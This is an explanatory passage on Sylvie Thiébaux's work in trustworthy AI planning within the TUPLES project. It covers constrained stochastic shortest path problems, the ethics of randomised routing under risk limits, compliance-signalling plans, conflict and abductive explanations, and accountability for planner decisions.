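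Members of the chair also sit on a joint committee of two standards bodies, Europe's EUROCAE and the American SAE, that is writing aviation's standard for machine learning. The committee published a statement of concerns in 2021. At the end of 2025 the standard, ED-324/ARP6983, was still a draft, and the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, was consulting on its first detailed guidance for trustworthy AI. The status of either may have changed during 2026. Until a standard is final, calling a system "certifiable" can only mean that it looks likely to meet that standard.

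Most TUPLES technologies reached technology readiness level 4 on the EU's scale, where a system counts as complete and qualified only at level 8. The only item that CORDIS places as high as 7 to 8 is the platform for the project's planning competition, which doesn't do any planning itself. The levels measure maturity, not safety, so a proof about a level 4 system is as valid as any other, but nobody has yet tested the proof's assumptions in daily operation. The only demonstrator that CORDIS describes as deployed with end users helps football clubs plan their squads, and it includes verification techniques.

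## Constraints, moral limits and explanations

When every available policy might reach an unsafe state, no policy can be proven safe. For example, any flight can meet a headwind and burn some of its reserve fuel, so a flight planner has to decide how much of this risk to accept. Since 2016 Thiébaux has published on the constrained stochastic shortest path problem (C-SSP), which is a way to write that decision down.

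### How a C-SSP works

An ordinary stochastic shortest path problem has a starting state, goal states, actions with costs, and a probability for each outcome of each action. The task is to find the policy that reaches a goal at the lowest expected cost. A C-SSP also limits the expected totals of other quantities, such as fuel or risk. The planner looks for the policy that minimises E[*C*₀] while keeping E[*C*ᵢ] ≤ *u*ᵢ for every *i* from 1 to *k*, where *C*₀ is the main cost of a run, *C*ᵢ is the run's total of the *i*th other quantity, and *u*ᵢ is the limit on it. To limit the probability of an event, an engineer adds a quantity that increases by 1 only the first time the event happens in a run, so its expected total equals the probability.

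Suppose a flight has two possible routes, and the probability of breaching the fuel reserve must not exceed 0.03.

| Policy | Expected cost | Probability of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Always route A | 10 | 0.06 |
| Always route B | 14 | 0.01 |
| A with probability 0.4, otherwise B | 12.4 | 0.03 |

If the planner picks A with probability *p*, the risk is 0.06*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*), which stays within the limit as long as *p* is at most 0.4. The expected cost is 14 − 4*p*, so the lowest-cost permitted policy sets *p* to 0.4 and saves 1.6 compared with always flying B. A policy can also randomise at many points along the way, but *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (2025) explains that any such policy is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones. The planner could therefore make a single random draw before take-off and follow the chosen route.

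Randomising also makes the computation easier. CSIRO's *Planning under uncertainty* lists a 2016 paper by Trevizan, Thiébaux, Santana and Williams on searching in "dual space", where the unknowns are the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state. The cost and the limited quantities are then weighted sums of these unknowns, which gives a linear programme that computers can solve efficiently. Without randomisation, the unknowns cannot vary smoothly and the problem is generally much harder.

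Thiébaux worked with Airbus on flight planning of this kind. Her ANU home page mentions methods for "4D flight planning", choosing a path through space and time under uncertain weather, fuel consumption and other constraints. It also describes a project on "risk-bounded mission plans" that combines C-SSPs with temporal logic, a notation for rules about order and timing such as "stay above the reserve until landing". The later TUPLES demonstrator for flight diversion seems to work differently. CORDIS reports that it computes routes with a mixture of reinforcement learning and A* search, and doesn't mention C-SSPs.

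### Choosing at random under a moral limit

The mixed policy meets the limit on average, but four flights in ten take route A, at twice the permitted risk. That might not matter if the limit were on delays, but it matters more if the limit exists to protect the people on board.

In 2022 Thiébaux co-wrote *Stochastic Policies in Morally Constrained (C-)SSPs*, a paper on randomised policies under moral constraints, for the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. dblp's bibliography of the conference, *AIES 2022*, lists her last of five authors, after Charles Evans, Claire Benn, Ignacio Ojea Quintana and Pamela Robinson. The flight example is convenient for testing the considerations on each side, some of which come from philosophers who did not work on the paper.

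An airline could defend the mixed policy on the grounds that it expects 30 breaches over a thousand flights, the number the limit allows. A passenger on route A could reply that the limit should still hold for each flight after the draw. As it stands, a rule that the risk must never rise above the limit later on would forbid most plans made under uncertainty. Suppose a storm forms on a single route one time in ten, and the chance of a breach is 0.3 if it forms and zero otherwise. The overall risk is 0.03 without any draw, but the rule would forbid this route because a flight that meets the storm runs ten times the permitted risk.

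A better reply from the passenger is that there may be no safer option once the storm has formed, whereas the airline put its passengers on route A when it could have flown route B for 4 more.

The airline could not justify the draw just by saying that everyone had the same chance of ending up on A. A lottery is a reasonable way to share a burden that somebody has to bear, such as missing the last place in a lifeboat, but nobody has to fly route A. Even before the draw, each passenger's risk is three times what it would be on B. If the airline keeps the savings, passengers get nothing in return for the extra risk.

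It may be easier to defend such a policy in a machine than in a person. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, reject the principle that we should program autonomous systems to do whatever a human ought to do in the same circumstances. One of their reasons is that programmers may not know who the victims and beneficiaries will be. They argue that this ignorance can justify a choice at the programming stage that an agent could not justify when acting. The engineer who sets the 0.4 doesn't know who will be on route A, while a dispatcher looking at tonight's result has the passenger list. The ignorance has to be real, so an engineer who knows that the late flights to one town usually get route A can't appeal to it.

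The defence also assumes that the dispatcher draws honestly. If a dispatcher who gets B secretly draws again, the probability of A rises to 0.64 and the risk to 0.042, well over the limit. An inspector couldn't tell this from a single flight on route A and would need a record of all the draws.

An airline that finds these objections convincing can ban randomisation and accept the extra 1.6 per flight. The objections mostly don't apply to a limit on a shared total, such as the noise over a town in a year, because it is the total that affects the residents. The C-SSP has the same form in both cases, so the engineer has to find out whom the limit protects before deciding whether a mixed policy is acceptable.

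### Duties that don't fit a number

A more basic objection is that some moral considerations can't be captured by numerical limits. One reason is that any particular limit looks arbitrary, since it is hard to say why a risk of 0.03 is acceptable and 0.04 is not. Risks also add up. Two actions with a risk of 0.02 each are both under a limit of 0.03, but together they carry a risk of almost 0.04. A C-SSP accounts for this within one problem, because its limit covers the whole run, but not across problems. If every flight has a risk of 0.03 and the flights are independent, a fleet making 100 flights has a 95% chance of at least one breach.

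Someone who thinks an act is simply forbidden can set the limit to zero. This also settles the worry about randomising, because a mixture has zero risk only if every policy in it has zero risk. But both routes have some risk, so the planner would find no permitted policy. That is a problem for an aircraft already in the air, which can't avoid both routes by staying on the ground.

Philosophers know this as a problem for any theory with absolute prohibitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that many of their standard cases avoid it by assuming certainty. In the trolley case, one person will certainly die if you turn the trolley, and five will if you don't. Critics have argued that theories with prohibitions give no satisfactory answer when an act only might break one. Lee-Stronach defends such theories in *Morality, Uncertainty*,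 using formal results to separate several versions that the debate had conflated. So the objection may apply to only some ways of handling prohibitions under risk.

Engineers can also state a duty as a logical rule. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) presents an algorithm that searches for the most useful policy among those that satisfy a rule in PCTL, a logic for statements about how likely events are over time. Thiébaux has worked on related constraints herself, and the bibliography *Sylvie Thiébaux* lists papers on them from 2017, 2018 and 2021. With such a logic, an engineer can require an aircraft to avoid a hospital at night unless the aircraft is short of fuel, a requirement that a limit on a total would express badly.

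Consent is harder to handle. An engineer can add the fact "passenger agreed to the risk" to the model and make it a condition of flying route A. The planner will then use route A only if that fact is true in the model. But before entering the fact, a person has to judge whether the passenger understood the risk and was free to refuse.

### Making compliance visible

Thiébaux's home page lists Humanising Machine Intelligence (HMI), the ANU project on ethics and computing, among her past projects. The clearest evidence of what she did there is *Computing Plans that Signal Normative Compliance*, a 2021 paper in her bibliography that was part of HMI, according to its poster. Claire Benn, her co-author on the 2022 paper, was a fellow of the project from 2019, according to Benn's CV.

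The 2021 paper is about plans that let an observer see that a system is following the rules. The algorithm finds the lowest-cost permitted plan, then the lowest-cost forbidden plan that would look the same to the observer. If the forbidden plan costs more by at least a set margin δ, a rule-breaker trying to minimise cost would have no reason to choose it, so the algorithm returns the permitted plan. Otherwise, it rules out that observation and starts again.

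For example, a delivery van might have a permitted road costing 10 and a forbidden short cut costing 7. An observer who sees only the van's arrival can't tell which it took. With a margin of 2, the algorithm rejects the permitted road because the forbidden way is cheaper. It might then send the van over a bridge with a camera, at a cost of 12, if the cheapest forbidden plan that also crosses the bridge costs 15. The owner accepts an extra cost of 2 to make the van's good behaviour visible. The method assumes that the observer knows these costs. The problem is also EXPSPACE-hard, which means the memory required can grow exponentially in the worst case.

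Thiébaux didn't lead HMI. The philosopher Seth Lazar led the project from 2018 to 2021, according to a CV published by MINT Lab, and UT Austin (2023) introduced the computer scientist Lexing Xie as its director. The statement that machine intelligence "cannot be morally neutral" comes from ANU's project page, *Humanising Machine Intelligence*, which doesn't mention Thiébaux. Lazar's remarks at the launch are also his own.

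### Explaining why a plan can't do everything

A dispatcher can learn why a delivery is missing from the plan from a conflict-based explanation, which lists the wishes that can't all be met together. Seeing the route can reassure an observer, but it doesn't explain the omission.

Suppose a van has 10 units of fuel and must return to the depot between deliveries. The round trip to the north shop takes 5 units, the south shop 4 and the west shop 3. The dispatcher would like all three deliveries and 2 units left over. There are two minimal conflicts, meaning sets of wishes that are impossible together but become possible if you drop any one of them:

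- north, south and west, which would take 12 units
- north, south and the reserve, which would take 11

The planner's proposed plan serves the north and west shops and keeps the reserve. If the dispatcher asks why it leaves out the south shop, the system can show that serving it would mean giving up either the north shop, or both the west shop and the reserve. The dispatcher may know that the north shop is closed for repairs, a fact missing from the planner's data, and can then change the plan.

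Finding the conflicts takes much more work than checking a plan. The number of combinations grows from 16 for four wishes to more than a million for 20, and the system has to prove that no plan achieves a combination before calling it impossible. CORDIS reports that TUPLES developed faster and approximate methods, and extended these explanations to problems with numbers and probabilities. The project applied them to the Beluga logistics problem, manufacturing, and flight diversion, where the wishes concern fuel, time, cost and safety.

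Thiébaux co-wrote one of the papers on probabilities, *Explaining the Space of SSP Policies via Policy-Property Dependencies* (2024), with Marcel Steinmetz, Daniel Höller and Florent Teichteil-Königsbuch. It concerns how the properties of a policy depend on one another, and relates this to planning with several objectives. In the flight example, an expected cost of at most 12 requires flying route A at least half the time, which makes the risk at least 0.035. A manager who wants a cost of 12 and a risk of 0.03 can therefore learn that no policy achieves both. A cost of 13 is possible at that risk, but only if a random draw decides the route, so the explanation would also show the manager what a ban on randomising rules out.

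### Explaining a neural network's choice

These explanations describe what is possible in the model, but they don't explain why a learned policy picked one action over another. *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning* (2023), by Renee Selvey, Alban Grastien and Thiébaux, addresses that problem. According to CORDIS, this line of work extended "abductive explanations" to neural network policies.

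An abductive explanation is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. For example, the van refuels at the depot when it has fewer than five units of fuel. Suppose it is at the depot with three units, it is raining, and it refuels. A solver can find an explanation by starting with all three facts and trying to drop each in turn. It can drop the rain, because the van refuels in any weather. It must keep the location, because the van might otherwise be at the shop, where the policy is to drive back. It must also keep the fuel level, because the tank might otherwise be full. The explanation is "at the depot with three units".

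The guarantee is useful because an explanation that merely sounds plausible could leave out the fact that made the difference. But it covers only one decision. ANITI's *TUPLES pour construire des systèmes de planification et d'ordonnancement de confiance* (2022) calls explaining whole plans "much more difficult". To explain a sequence of decisions in the same way, the solver would need to find facts about the starting state that determine all of them. Even then, a correct explanation would not show that the policy is good, since a policy that sends a van off without its parcel also has an abductive explanation for that decision.

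### Language models in the conversation

In *Conversational Goal-Conflict Explanations in Planning via Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), Guilhem Fouilhé, Rebecca Eifler, Antonin Poché, Thiébaux and Nicholas Asher used several language model agents to let people ask about conflicts between goals in ordinary language instead of reading sets of logical facts. TUPLES also built IPEXCO, a platform on which users question a plan and then revise their wishes. It has a conversational interface based on a language model, and according to CORDIS, the project used it for Beluga.

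Someone could check a claim such as "you can't have all three" if planning software computed the conflict, but the claim may be a guess if the language model did. The CORDIS description calls the language model an "interface", which suggests that it translates between the user and conventional planning software, but doesn't specify which of the two computes the conflicts.

The model can also mistranslate a question. A dispatcher might ask whether the van can serve the south shop "if we skip west", meaning only today, and the model might drop the west shop permanently. The planner would then correctly answer a question the dispatcher didn't ask. Showing users the formal version of their question before the planner answers it would catch some of these mistakes.

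### Who has to answer for the decision?

Accountability, one of the EU's seven requirements, means that a person or organisation must answer for a decision and can face consequences. An explanation helps with accountability but doesn't produce it. If a flight on route A breaches its reserve, the explanation might be that the risk was within the limit and the draw came out as A. A manager chose the limit, an engineer estimated the 0.06, and a dispatcher approved the flight, but the explanation doesn't determine which of them should answer to the passengers.

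The limit in a C-SSP is written down, so an investigator can ask who set it. A limit that a neural network has learned from its training data would be much harder to find. With interactive explanations, responsibility is less clear. If a Beluga operator gives up the wish to keep one rack free, the record will show that the operator made the choice, although the real cause may be that management bought too few racks. To avoid this, a company would have to record who set each limit and who may relax it, and give someone outside the team the power to review both.

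The TUPLES self-assessment tool doesn't provide such an outsider, because developers use it to examine their own systems. Its descriptions have also become more modest. In 2022 ANITI promised a tool to "validate the confidence level" of a planning application, whereas AI4Europe's *Self-Assessment Tool* describes one that "increases awareness" of good practice and guidelines. Raising awareness is a reasonable use for a questionnaire, but completing one is only evidence that the developer has considered the issues, not that the system deserves trust.

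### Will trust lead to adoption?

Czech Technical University's *Building tools for trustworthy AI systems* makes the commercial case for this work, saying that current planning methods "do not inspire enough confidence to be massively adopted". The EU summary on CORDIS makes the more cautious claim that the benefits will be huge only "if trustworthiness ends up driving mass adoption". Both are project texts, and Thiébaux doesn't make this argument in her talk abstracts.

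The argument works only if lack of confidence is what keeps companies from using planners. It may be one reason, but a factory might also reject a planner because describing its operations costs too much or the software is too slow. Better explanations would do little to solve either problem.

It also needs people's confidence to rise when a system becomes more trustworthy. The project asked some users what would influence their trust, according to CORDIS, and its psychologists helped to propose ways of measuring trustworthiness, as the AI-on-Demand Platform reports. The publications listed by CORDIS include a 2025 card-sorting study by Sofia Morandini and colleagues on how users in aerospace manufacturing see explainability. Card sorting, in which participants arrange written items into groups or an order, can show which explanations people say they want, but not whether they decide better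 with them.

A more direct test would give two groups of operators the same planner, with explanations for only one group, and include some plans that are wrong. If the explanations work, operators who see them should accept more of the good plans and reject more of the bad ones. If they accept more of both, the explanations have increased adoption by making people less careful.
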